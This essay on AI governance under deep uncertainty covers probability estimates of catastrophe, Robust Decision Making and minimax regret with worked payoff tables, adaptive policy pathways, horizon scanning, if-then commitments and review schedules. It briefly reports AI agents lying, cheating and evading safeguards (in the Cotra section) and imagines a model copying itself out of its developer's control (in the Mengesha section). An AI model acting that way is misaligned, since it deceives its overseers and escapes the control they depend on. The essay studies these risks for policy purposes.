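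Uncertainty about probabilities matters more when the stakes are this high. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Either could justify drastic measures, but not the same ones, and nobody can show which probability is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that study its risks. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

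Even if every earlier step is right, this conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof, and evidence about AI can't settle that. Many countries require a drug company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Someone who would hold AI developers to the same standard could say that inaction exposes her to a danger she reasonably rejects. The argument is also stronger against bans than against a duty to report test results.

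Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They note that similar demands delayed regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They think the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks.

### Unreliable does not mean low

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI catastrophe was only one of many distant possibilities and should not impress anyone much. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to assume it is safe. Simple arithmetic supports him, since someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% gets an average of about 2.8%, nearly all of it from the 10% estimate. She could treat the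 risk as zero only if she were almost certain that the high estimates were wrong.

However, a probability doesn't deserve weight just because someone has stated it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether readers would take them seriously if they forecast an 80% chance of an alien landing without explaining why. Ignorance doesn't justify a moderate number either. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and, trying to be modest, gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The case for thinking that people might lose control of AI rules out a probability of zero, and the spread of estimates adds little to that case.

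Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which they do not claim is zero. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus asks how much restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is a forecast about an unprecedented event, so their own objections to such forecasts apply to it. Hickman thinks that giving numbers would at least expose such assumptions. If a large AI-enabled cyberattack moved one person's estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand, and another's from 10% to 10.2%, a reader could tell that only the first had been surprised.

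### Whether science can keep up

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, accepts more of the skeptics' case than most people who share her fears. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are informative. Science's strict standards let people with different starting beliefs agree on facts, and she thinks relaxing those standards in policymaking would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI rules.

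Cotra objects that conservative standards take too long to meet, and writes that with AI they "have a serious chance of getting us killed". After Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emissions, scientists took about eighty years to reach even a rough consensus. Cotra also points out that findings about AI go out of date quickly. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, it broke down because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid having to work without AI.

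She still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support technical standards, because AI agents have already lied, cheated and evaded safeguards in thousands of public cases. Judging whether that consensus will come soon enough requires a forecast. It also depends on how much we can learn about large failures from small ones, and titotal's terrorism example is a reason for caution about that inference.

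### What the skeptics would do

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of benchmark results, job losses or military spending on AI can be useful. These are not unique or rare events, so a good record of predicting them is evidence of skill. The two admit that effects on jobs and military spending are harder to define and measure than benchmark results, but warn that a question about test scores may miss what matters. For example, they agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little for policy because the question defined parity by exam results.

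They also accept that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They describe AI as a "normal technology" that spreads slowly, but this does little to reduce these risks, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They concede that limiting access to advanced models might help briefly, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

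Some critics of basing AI policy on distant probabilities want stronger justification for rules that act on anticipated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal legislative process. Since freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, these critics expect attempts to restrict access to dangerous capabilities to become more intrusive and then fail. They would rather spend on resilience, by paying people to find software flaws, using AI to test hospital networks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would be useful even if the risk from AI turned out to be small.

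None of this requires a P(doom), but it does require some estimates. A government with a limited budget has to divide its spending between hospital networks and DNA screening, and the sensible split depends partly on which attack is more likely and how much each measure would reduce the damage.

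## The case for policies that hold up across many futures

A government that doesn't know whether an attack on hospital networks is more likely than an engineered virus still has to set a budget. It could look for a robust budget, one that does tolerably well in either case and in as many others as its staff can think of, instead of trying to estimate the two probabilities.

Preparing for the most likely danger can leave a country exposed even when the prediction is nearly right. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the UK, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid-19.

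Robust Decision Making uses computers to help find policies that hold up across many futures. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes its purpose as better decisions rather than better predictions. Lempert and colleagues first applied it in full to a long-range problem in 2003, asking how the world economy could grow for a century without ruining the environment.

### Policies, uncertainties, models and measures

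Analysts begin by listing the policies a government could adopt, the uncertainties it can't control and the measures people will use to judge the results. They also need a model, or several rival models, of how these things affect one another. For an AI law, the policies might include licences for developers and a duty to report accidents. The uncertainties might include how fast capability grows and how soon firms adopt AI, and the measures might be incomes and deaths. The model would include an estimate of how much a licence slows a developer down.

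Each run of the model tests one policy in one future. Lempert and colleagues use the model to produce as wide a range of futures as possible, without asking which is most likely. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters. They can remove a future later if it affects the choice of policy and nobody finds it believable.

People who disagree about values don't have to agree on one measure. The 2003 study scored every future on four measures, which counted either the rich countries or the whole world, with or without the environment.

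To compare policies, the analysts calculate regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same future:

regret = best score that any policy gets in that future − this policy's score

A policy's regret in a given future is how far it scores below the best policy for that future. If a policy scores 3 where the best policy scores 5, its regret is 2. A policy that does badly in a future where no other policy would have done better has zero regret there. A robust policy has low regret in most futures and on most measures.

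### Breaking a policy and redesigning it

Lempert and colleagues started with 16 fixed policies. Each added 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points to the yearly rate at which pollution per dollar of output fell, with separate settings for rich and poor countries. They tested one policy, "Slight Speed-Up", which added one point everywhere, in 121 combinations of economic growth and technical progress. The policy had little regret in almost all of them on a measure that covered only rich countries and ignored the environment. But it failed badly wherever economies grew faster than pollution per dollar fell, once the measure included the whole world and its environment.

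A "Crash Effort" coped with those futures but wasted money in futures where the problem would have largely solved itself. A computer then searched for the worst futures for each of the 16 policies. Every policy failed badly on at least one measure across a wide range of futures.

Scenario planners usually check a plan against only a handful of futures, each written as a detailed story. The Global Scenario Group had written three kinds of story about this problem, one of which ended in social collapse. When Lempert and colleagues recreated one story of each kind in their model, Slight Speed-Up did well in all three on all four measures. A planner who relied on those stories would have accepted it, although it failed in futures that differed only slightly from the collapse story. This is a strong argument for running thousands of futures instead of three.

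Since no fixed policy was robust, the researchers tried policies that adjust. "No Increase" set an emissions target for 2010 and changed course every year to meet it. It looked good until a computer search turned up a future in which cutting pollution cost poor countries about ten times as much as it had in the past. Insisting on the target in that future wrecked their economies.

The next version, "Safety Valve", relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of national income. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, use a safety valve on emissions cuts as an example of a policy with a built-in way to change. "Safety Valve" still failed badly in 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst one, pollution control was expensive and people were very vulnerable to pollution, so relaxing the target led to waves of epidemics.

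The researchers stopped redesigning Safety Valve and asked how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. The best alternative, which enforced its emissions targets whatever the cost, had less regret on average than Safety Valve only if each bad future was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other 2,227. The bad futures would then have a combined probability of a little under 19%, compared with about 2% if all 2,278 futures were equally likely.

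A legislator choosing between these policies only has to judge whether the probability of the troublesome futures is above or below roughly 19%, much as she had to judge whether the chance of a disaster was above *C*/*L* when she considered a precaution. *Adapt or Perish*, a 2013 review of planning methods, describes this as the last step of Robust Decision Making, in which decision makers plot each policy's average performance against the probability of the troublesome futures and then choose.

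The 2003 study was a demonstration that used a simple model, with RAND colleagues standing in for the public, and it makes no recommendations about the environment. Its worst case for Safety Valve assumed that future leaders of poor countries would give no weight to their people's health, and real participants might have rejected that future. The search could also only find policies already programmed into the model, which could not represent public health programmes that might have prevented the epidemics.

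### Planned switches

Safety Valve adjusts a single policy. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to plan a sequence of policies and decide in advance when to move from one to the next. The paper illustrates the method with water management in the Rhine delta, where the Dutch government has to build for a sea level it can't predict. In the paper's scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the Dutch population falls from 16 million to 12 million or rises to 24 million.

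The planners first define success in terms they can check. For the delta, success meant no floods for the next hundred years, a water shortage no more than about once a decade and no harm to nature. They then look for each policy's tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting those aims. They call the date when a policy reaches that point its "sell-by date". This date depends on the scenario, since a dike lasts longer if the sea rises slowly. A rough date is good enough, such as 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

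Much of the Netherlands' fresh water comes from the IJsselmeer, a large lake. Haasnoot and colleagues estimate that the existing policy for the lake will work for about 30 years, and that improvements could add about ten. After that, the government could store more water by raising the lake in spring, draw the lake down further in droughts, or get farmers to use less. The planners join such options into pathways and draw them like a metro map. Each policy is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the stations mark where planners can switch to another policy.

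The map shows which early choices rule out later ones. As the sea rises, the lake can keep draining into it by gravity only if the government raises the lake and its dikes too. If the government instead keeps the lake low and builds large pumps, it can no longer store extra water by raising the lake. AI policy involves similar choices, since a government cannot recall every copy of a model once a developer has released it for anyone to download.

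Finally, the planners decide what to monitor and set triggers in advance, which are observable events or thresholds that start a review or an action. A trigger must come early enough to leave time to switch policies. If a policy will fail in 2040 and its replacement takes ten years to build, the trigger must go off by 2030.

There is little evidence that planning this way leads to better results, and it is harder to test than forecasting, where old forecasts can be scored against what happened. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an older warning that the outcome of one plan can't prove the method behind it unless someone carries out a competing plan alongside it. Their own example relies on many simplifications, including climate and economic change at a steady rate, and they offer it only as a first, tentative test.

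### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing between three ways to regulate AI and considers only two futures. AI causes few serious accidents in the mild future and many in the severe one. Light rules leave developers mostly alone, while strict rules require a licence for every advanced system. Staged rules start light, include funding for monitoring, and tighten if accidents increase. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

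| Policy | Payoff if mild | Payoff if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Strict rules | 40 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Staged rules | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Staged rules are not the best choice in either future, but they never fall more than 20 short of it. The statistician L. J. Savage described a method, now usually called minimax regret, of choosing the policy whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest, which here means choosing staged rules.

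Someone who prefers to use probabilities may well choose staged rules too. If the severe future has probability *p*, the expected payoffs are 100 − 100*p* for light rules, 40 + 40*p* for strict rules and 80 − 20*p* for staged rules. Staged rules have a higher expected payoff than light rules when *p* is above 25%, and a higher one than strict rules when *p* is below 67%. Two officials who put *p* at 30% and 60% can therefore both vote for staged rules. An official who puts it at 5% would still do better on average with light rules, and the regret columns give her no reason to change her estimate.

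The case for staged rules also depends on tightening them in time. If the warning signs came so late that staged rules scored only 25 in the severe future instead of 60, their largest regret would be 55, still the smallest of the three policies. But at every value of *p*, either light or strict rules would have a higher expected payoff than staged rules.

### How an unused option can change the choice

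Now suppose someone proposes a moratorium on advanced AI, which would score 0 in the mild future and 160 in the severe one. The original policies' payoffs stay the same, but the best available score in the severe future rises from 80 to 160, so each original policy has 80 more regret there.

| Policy | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 160 | 160 |
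| Strict rules | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Staged rules | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Moratorium | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Strict rules now have the smallest maximum regret, so the government has switched to them from staged rules because of the moratorium, an option it did not choose. Decision theorists have long counted this kind of switch against minimax regret, and in this example the new choice is hard to defend. Strict rules no longer have the highest expected payoff at any probability of the severe future. Light rules do below 25%, staged rules from 25% to 44%, and the moratorium above that. Even tossing a coin between staged rules and the moratorium would be better than choosing strict rules. It would average 40 in the mild future, the same as strict rules, and 110 in the severe one, where strict rules get 80. A lobby that wanted strict rules could exploit minimax regret by proposing a moratorium that it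 knew would never pass.

A defender of regret can answer that including the moratorium gives the government useful information. If a score of 160 was achievable in the severe future, people there could fairly complain about a law that got them only 60. Lempert and colleagues think of regret as a comparison that people will make in hindsight, and they accept that a policy's robustness depends on the available alternatives. The defender's answer works only if the moratorium is feasible, so analysts who use regret have to exclude options that no government could carry out.

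Robust Decision Making also doesn't apply the minimax rule mechanically. Lempert and colleagues list several other faults that Savage found in the rule. It may fail to rank policies clearly, people can manipulate it by lying about their views, and it gives a view the same weight whether one person or a million hold it. Lempert and colleagues instead use the pattern of regret to find a policy's weak points, and then tell decision-makers what they would have to believe to reject that policy.

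Another solution is to set a fixed standard, as Haasnoot and colleagues do when they define success. If the government requires at least 50 in both futures, staged rules pass and the other policies fail, whether or not the moratorium is among the options. But somebody has to choose the standard, and the result depends on that choice. Strict rules also pass if the standard is 40, and no policy passes if it is 70.

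Savage's minimax regret rule can also be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, which is its most serious fault for AI policy. Suppose the moratorium scored 10,000 in the severe future because it alone prevented a catastrophe. Every other policy would then have a largest regret above 9,900, compared with 100 for the moratorium. The rule would choose the moratorium even if the severe future had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. Anyone who objects to basing policy on a doubtful P(doom) has even more reason to object to this rule, because it gives the catastrophe decisive weight without using any estimate of its probability.

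### Choosing which futures to run

A second objection is that analysts bring probabilities back in when they choose which futures to run. Mengesha and colleagues concede that if nobody assigns weights to the scenarios, the mix of scenarios acts as the weighting. They give the example of a US list of emergency capabilities based on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. A capability useful only against terrorists would have looked useful in 80% of futures.

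The same thing happens in the worked example. If the analysts run nine mild futures and one severe one and average the payoffs, light rules score highest at 90, ahead of staged rules at 78. With five of each, staged rules score highest at 70. With one mild and nine severe, strict rules score highest at 76. Averaging the payoffs amounts to using the share of runs as a probability, whether or not the analysts intend this.

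Comparing policies by their largest regret avoids part of this problem, because extra copies of a future don't change the largest regret. But the result still depends on which futures are included. If the analysts drop the severe future as implausible, light rules win with no regret. Lempert and colleagues generated 5,000 futures for their final test and discarded more than half because the population in 2050 fell outside the range they considered plausible. In the test, this was the same as giving those futures a probability of zero.

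The objection is correct, but the method is still useful. Robust Decision Making replaces dozens of probabilities at the start of an analysis with a few rough judgements about what is plausible and, usually, one more precise question at the end. The number of runs can have little effect on that question. If the 2003 study had included twice as many bad futures of the same kinds, the "ten times as likely" figure would have halved, but the combined probability needed to reject Safety Valve would have stayed a little under 19%. That threshold would have changed if the bad futures had been of different kinds.

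How much this helps depends on where the threshold falls. In the first table, an official who gives the severe future a 0.1% chance and one who gives it 10% would both choose light rules, so they don't need to agree on the probability. But if light rules scored −1,900 in the severe future instead of 0, staged rules would be better whenever the probability was above about 1%, and the two officials would choose differently. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of 100 or more, so thresholds like this one will often fall between two people's estimates.

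### What researchers have done for AI

Researchers have been recommending these methods for AI since at least 2023, but none of the main examples includes a simulation that compares AI policies across many futures. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a 2023 series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the methods to people who work on AI governance. It proposes a way to build models in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules, and then search for policies that hold up, but it reports no results.

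In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. They advise governments to use these forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to optimise policy around a single date. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The paper also suggests triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

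They add that plans made for hard scenarios often turn out useful in easier ones. This is probably true of emergency drills and monitoring. It is less obviously true of restrictions, which can have large downsides in a mild future, as strict rules do in the worked example. A simulation could show which measures remain useful in easier scenarios, but their paper is a review with recommendations and does not include one.

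Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies, governments and others would coordinate their response to one. He thinks more prevention would probably still be worthwhile, but that it can't stop every failure. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but then fail to improve itself, and existing policies have no clear response to that. He proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to each scenario, and reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts.

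This approach borrows the stress test from Robust Decision Making but replaces the computer model with written plans and exercises, so it can start now, without agreement on how AI development works. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out. A registry can reveal that two plans conflict, but not how well either would work.

Mengesha and colleagues come closest to carrying out an analysis. They collected scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. To get a varied set, they chose three yes-or-no features for each kind, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. When several fitted, they chose the most severe, which biases the set towards severe outcomes. They then rated how much various government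 capabilities would help in each scenario.

They compared the capabilities under several decision rules. One counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without doing serious harm. Another counted only those in which it would change the course of the crisis. Under most of the rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. If that result holds, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious it wants to be. But under the rule that required changing the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

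These results are only illustrative. The researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities by hand, each at most twice, and they call the ranking tentative. They didn't model what would happen if a government had or lacked a capability, so the ratings record their expectations. The method also provides no timing for investing in a capability, which a plan with triggers would need.

Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model describes how people estimate risks. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves catastrophes out of the last group, and insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it gave them the street corner, wind speed and amount of radioactive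 caesium for a car bomb in Atlanta and asked them to estimate the likely losses.

In their model, this process estimates risk better than past events alone, given reasonable assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios. It could supply Robust Decision Making with futures that nobody would otherwise have included. But the process ends by assigning each catastrophe a probability, a step that Robust Decision Making is designed to postpone, and it does not test which policies would hold up in the catastrophes it describes.

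Researchers who wanted to do for AI what the 2003 study did for the environment would have to write equations for how a licence changes the pace of development, how that pace changes the number of accidents, and how governments and companies react. They would not need to get the equations right, since they could run many versions. But Lempert and colleagues were able to check their range of futures against more than a century of American growth and carbon emissions, and against several decades of figures from China, India and Brazil. Researchers have no comparable record of how economies respond to rules on advanced AI.

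## The case for scanning ahead and revising rules on a schedule

A government that has no record of how economies respond to AI rules could start to build one by passing a modest rule, watching what happens and changing the rule as it learns. People who favour this approach expect the first version to be wrong in places, so they want the law to include a way to correct it.

David Collingridge made the best-known argument for this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and cities may depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. He doubted that anyone could learn to predict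 such effects reliably, so he recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct at low cost.

AI policy faces a version of Collingridge's dilemma that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

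In Collingridge's account, people lose control of a technology because they come to depend on it. That may be happening with AI, since at least 700 million people a week were using the leading systems when the report came out in February 2026. But the evidence dilemma would exist even if nobody depended on AI because, as Cotra pointed out, findings about AI go out of date quickly.

### How a horizon scan works

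Horizon scanning is an organised, repeated search for early signs of developments that may matter later. *Horizon scanning — tips and tricks* (Schindler and Guadarrama Baena, 2023), a guide for European environment agencies, distinguishes it from reviewing trends that are already visible. Scanners look for "weak signals", which few people have noticed and which may exist in only one region. They might find these signals at conferences, on blogs or in science fiction. The guide advises starting with a question at least ten years ahead, because shortening a question's time horizon is easier than extending it.

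A scan usually lists possibilities without probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Its defenders accept this because they want the scan to help people prepare. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) makes this case for a yearly scan of threats to wildlife.

Scans in different fields follow much the same steps. *Models of integrated care for older people with frailty*, a review of health services, lists them as detecting signals, filtering them, choosing priorities, assessing them, and sharing and updating the results. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, is one example, and was the seventeenth in an annual series.

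Their panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted about 700 people, and each panellist submitted two to five issues, for a total of 96. The organisers removed six outside the scan's scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88. Each panellist then privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact over the next five to ten years. Because people tire when scoring a long list, the organisers gave out three versions in different orders.

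The organisers converted the scores to ranks, selected the leading issues, and dropped some that more than 55% of the panel had already heard of. That left 35 for a workshop in September 2025. Each panellist examined four or five issues that somebody else had submitted. The panel discussed each issue and scored it again, and the 15 with the best median ranks went into the published list. They included the plastic cable that military drones trail, which can trap animals, and weight-loss drugs, which might reduce the demand for farmland if people eat less beef.

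Using ranks stops a generous scorer from having more influence than a strict one, and using the median stops a few enthusiasts from pushing an issue to the top. But the median can give a low rank to a warning that only specialists understand. If ten of the 26 panellists ranked an issue first out of 35 and the other 16 ranked it last, its median rank would be last, even though its average rank would be about 22nd. The workshop gives those ten a chance to persuade the others before the final vote.

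*Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* calls the irrelevant signals that a search brings in "noise" and the relevant ones it misses "silence". A looser filter produces more noise and less silence. Silence is the more dangerous error for AI policy. It is also harder to notice, because missed developments don't appear in the scan's results.

Someone then has to respond to the list. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, warns that findings stay vague until somebody works out what they mean for a particular organisation. For example, a financial regulator can't act on "AI agents may start to trade with one another" until her staff work out which of her rules assume a human trader. Sigmund, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, think decision-makers are more likely to use a scan if they helped design it. They also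 want scans to include people outside universities and rich countries. In one case, local fishermen were the first to notice dying fish, which led the government to act on cyanide from a steel plant.

### What AI tools change

AI systems can read far more documents than a panel of 26. In mid-2025 the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 people in 55 countries who do foresight work. According to the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), about two-thirds used AI. Of those, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning. Most used it for simple research tasks, where it might speed up their work by 10% to 15%. A very few organisations had built tools that collected and analysed signals automatically.

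The most common complaint, from 30% of respondents, was that the results were unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Some said that AI systems draw on existing knowledge, so they struggle to identify unlikely events and possible disruptions. If so, the tools are weakest at the task that most distinguishes a scan from a news summary. Respondents also worried about a bias towards English-language and Western sources, though AI could also reduce that bias. Sigmund and colleagues suggest using language models to translate local news, which would bring in reports that scientific journals miss.

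The survey recorded opinions and did not compare the signals people found with and without AI. The tools have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Cuhls reported an older concern that may stay relevant for longer. Some practitioners feared that decision-makers would treat automated "prediction", which was really extrapolation, as a substitute for the rest of the process.

### Ways to build revision into a rule

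Scanning ahead achieves little if nobody can change a rule in response. Legislators can provide for changes in several ways, which differ mainly in what starts the process and what happens if nobody acts.

| Tool | What sets it off | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | A date | The old rule stays |
| Sunset clause | A date | The rule expires |
| Power to update a threshold | A regulator's decision | The old threshold stays |
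| Trigger | An event or measurement fixed in advance | Depends on whether it starts a review or an automatic action |
| If-then commitment | A dangerous capability | The developer must wait until safeguards are ready |

Periodic review requires a rule to be re-examined on set dates but leaves it in force, so people who want a change have to win support for it. A sunset clause reverses this by ending the rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. The US Congress gave its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons a ten-year limit and did not renew it, so the ban lapsed in 2004 without a vote to repeal it. People who mainly fear overregulation of AI will prefer a sunset clause, but those more worried about a catastrophe will want the rule to stay in force when legislators can't agree.

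Legislators can also set a rule's purpose in law and let a regulator change the numbers, as the EU's AI Act does with the computing power threshold used to identify the most capable models. This is faster than passing a new law, but it gives elected representatives less say in each change.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviewing arrangements every three or six months and adding triggers that automatically tighten controls when certain capabilities or patterns of misuse appear. Xavier has not tested the scheme, but the two tools compensate for each other's weaknesses. Triggers can tighten controls between reviews, but only in response to events that somebody anticipated. Developments that nobody anticipated can be dealt with at the next scheduled review.

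### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay releasing the model and, if necessary, stop developing it. Companies can adopt these commitments voluntarily, or regulators can impose them.

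His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. He calls such an ability a "tripwire capability" and proposes six candidates in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). The model's developer could offer it only in ways that reliably prevented determined users from getting this advice. The developer would also have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it, because anyone with a copy can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

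Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about timing could accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect strong safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect developers to pay for little more than the tests. They still have to agree on which capability is dangerous and which safeguards would be enough.

They also need a test. Ideally, researchers would ask novices to make a weapon, give half of them the AI model and compare the results, but that would mean making and releasing weapons. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe. They could also have a human expert play a future AI model, advising novices by text message, and turn the transcripts into quick test questions. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were simpler and asked a model questions about chemistry or biology.

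Easy tests are better at ruling the danger out than at confirming it. If a model does badly on easy questions even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't guide a novice. But it may also be unable to guide one despite doing well, perhaps because it has only memorised similar questions. A commitment can therefore require safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near, which leaves what Karnofsky calls a "buffer".

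### Planned adaptation outside AI

Regulators in other fields have been revising rules this way for decades. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for examples in US environmental, health and safety regulation. They counted a programme only if it planned to revise its rules as knowledge improved and also took steps to produce that knowledge, and they found few that qualified.

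Air pollution is the clearest case. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. In 1997 the agency set its first limits on fine particles, relying heavily on two studies that linked the particles to early deaths. Industry groups disputed the studies. Congress paid for more research, and the Health Effects Institute, which the agency and carmakers both fund, reanalysed the original data and largely confirmed the findings. In 2006 the agency cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre.

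In US aviation, one agency investigates accidents and recommends changes, while another writes the rules. The investigators therefore don't have to judge their own regulations, and they can openly criticise the regulator if it ignores their recommendations.

The comparison with AI is encouraging about institutions but less so about speed. Fine particles affect lungs today much as they did in 1997, so a ten-year study is still useful when it ends, whereas developers may replace an AI model before a one-year study of it is finished. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) points out that legislators often leave a law unchanged for five or ten years, and argues that this works only in mature industries where change is slow and predictable.

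### How often to review

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every *D* months, and a government reviews its rules every *T* months. Between one review and the next, the measure grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*D*)

If it doubles every six months, a yearly review meets a fourfold change and a four-yearly review meets a 256-fold one.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
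|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 years | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 years | 4,096 | 256 | 16 |

These rates are plausible. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks therefore at least tripled in a year, doubling every 7.6 months or faster. If that rate continued, it would grow at least 81-fold between reviews held four years apart.

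Governments also take time to turn evidence into rules. If the process takes 18 months and reviews are yearly, each version of a rule rests on evidence that is 18 months old when the rule takes effect and 30 months old when it is replaced. If capability doubles every six months, it will have grown eightfold since the evidence was gathered by the time the rule takes effect, and 32-fold by the time it is replaced. Holding reviews every six months would reduce the 32-fold growth to 16-fold. Keeping yearly reviews but shortening the process to six months would reduce growth to twofold when the rule takes effect and eightfold when it is replaced. In this example, a government gains more by acting faster on each review than by holding reviews more often, which is the best argument for letting regulators update thresholds without a new law.

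The same arithmetic shows how large a buffer a trigger needs. If safeguards take a year to build and capability doubles every six months, the trigger has to go off at a quarter of the dangerous level. But if progress speeds up to a doubling every four months, capability will reach the dangerous level after eight months, four months before the safeguards are ready. A trigger at an eighth of the dangerous level would leave enough time in both cases, though at the slower rate developers would have to start six months earlier than necessary. A government that relies on triggers therefore still has to estimate how quickly capability will grow from the trigger level to the dangerous level, even though it doesn't have to predict when the dangerous capability will arrive.

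A 256-fold change in a measure would probably outdate a rule that applies only above a certain test score or amount of computing power. But the change doesn't mean that AI has become 256 times as dangerous, and a duty to report serious accidents could stay the same. Legislators can therefore reduce the need for reviews by putting duties in the law itself and letting a regulator set the thresholds.

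### Legal certainty and lobbying

Companies complain that changing rules make it hard to plan. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) notes that industry groups have asked for stable, consistent definitions and warned that premature laws would create uncertainty. A company that expects to use a data centre for fifteen years would want to know what it will be allowed to run there.

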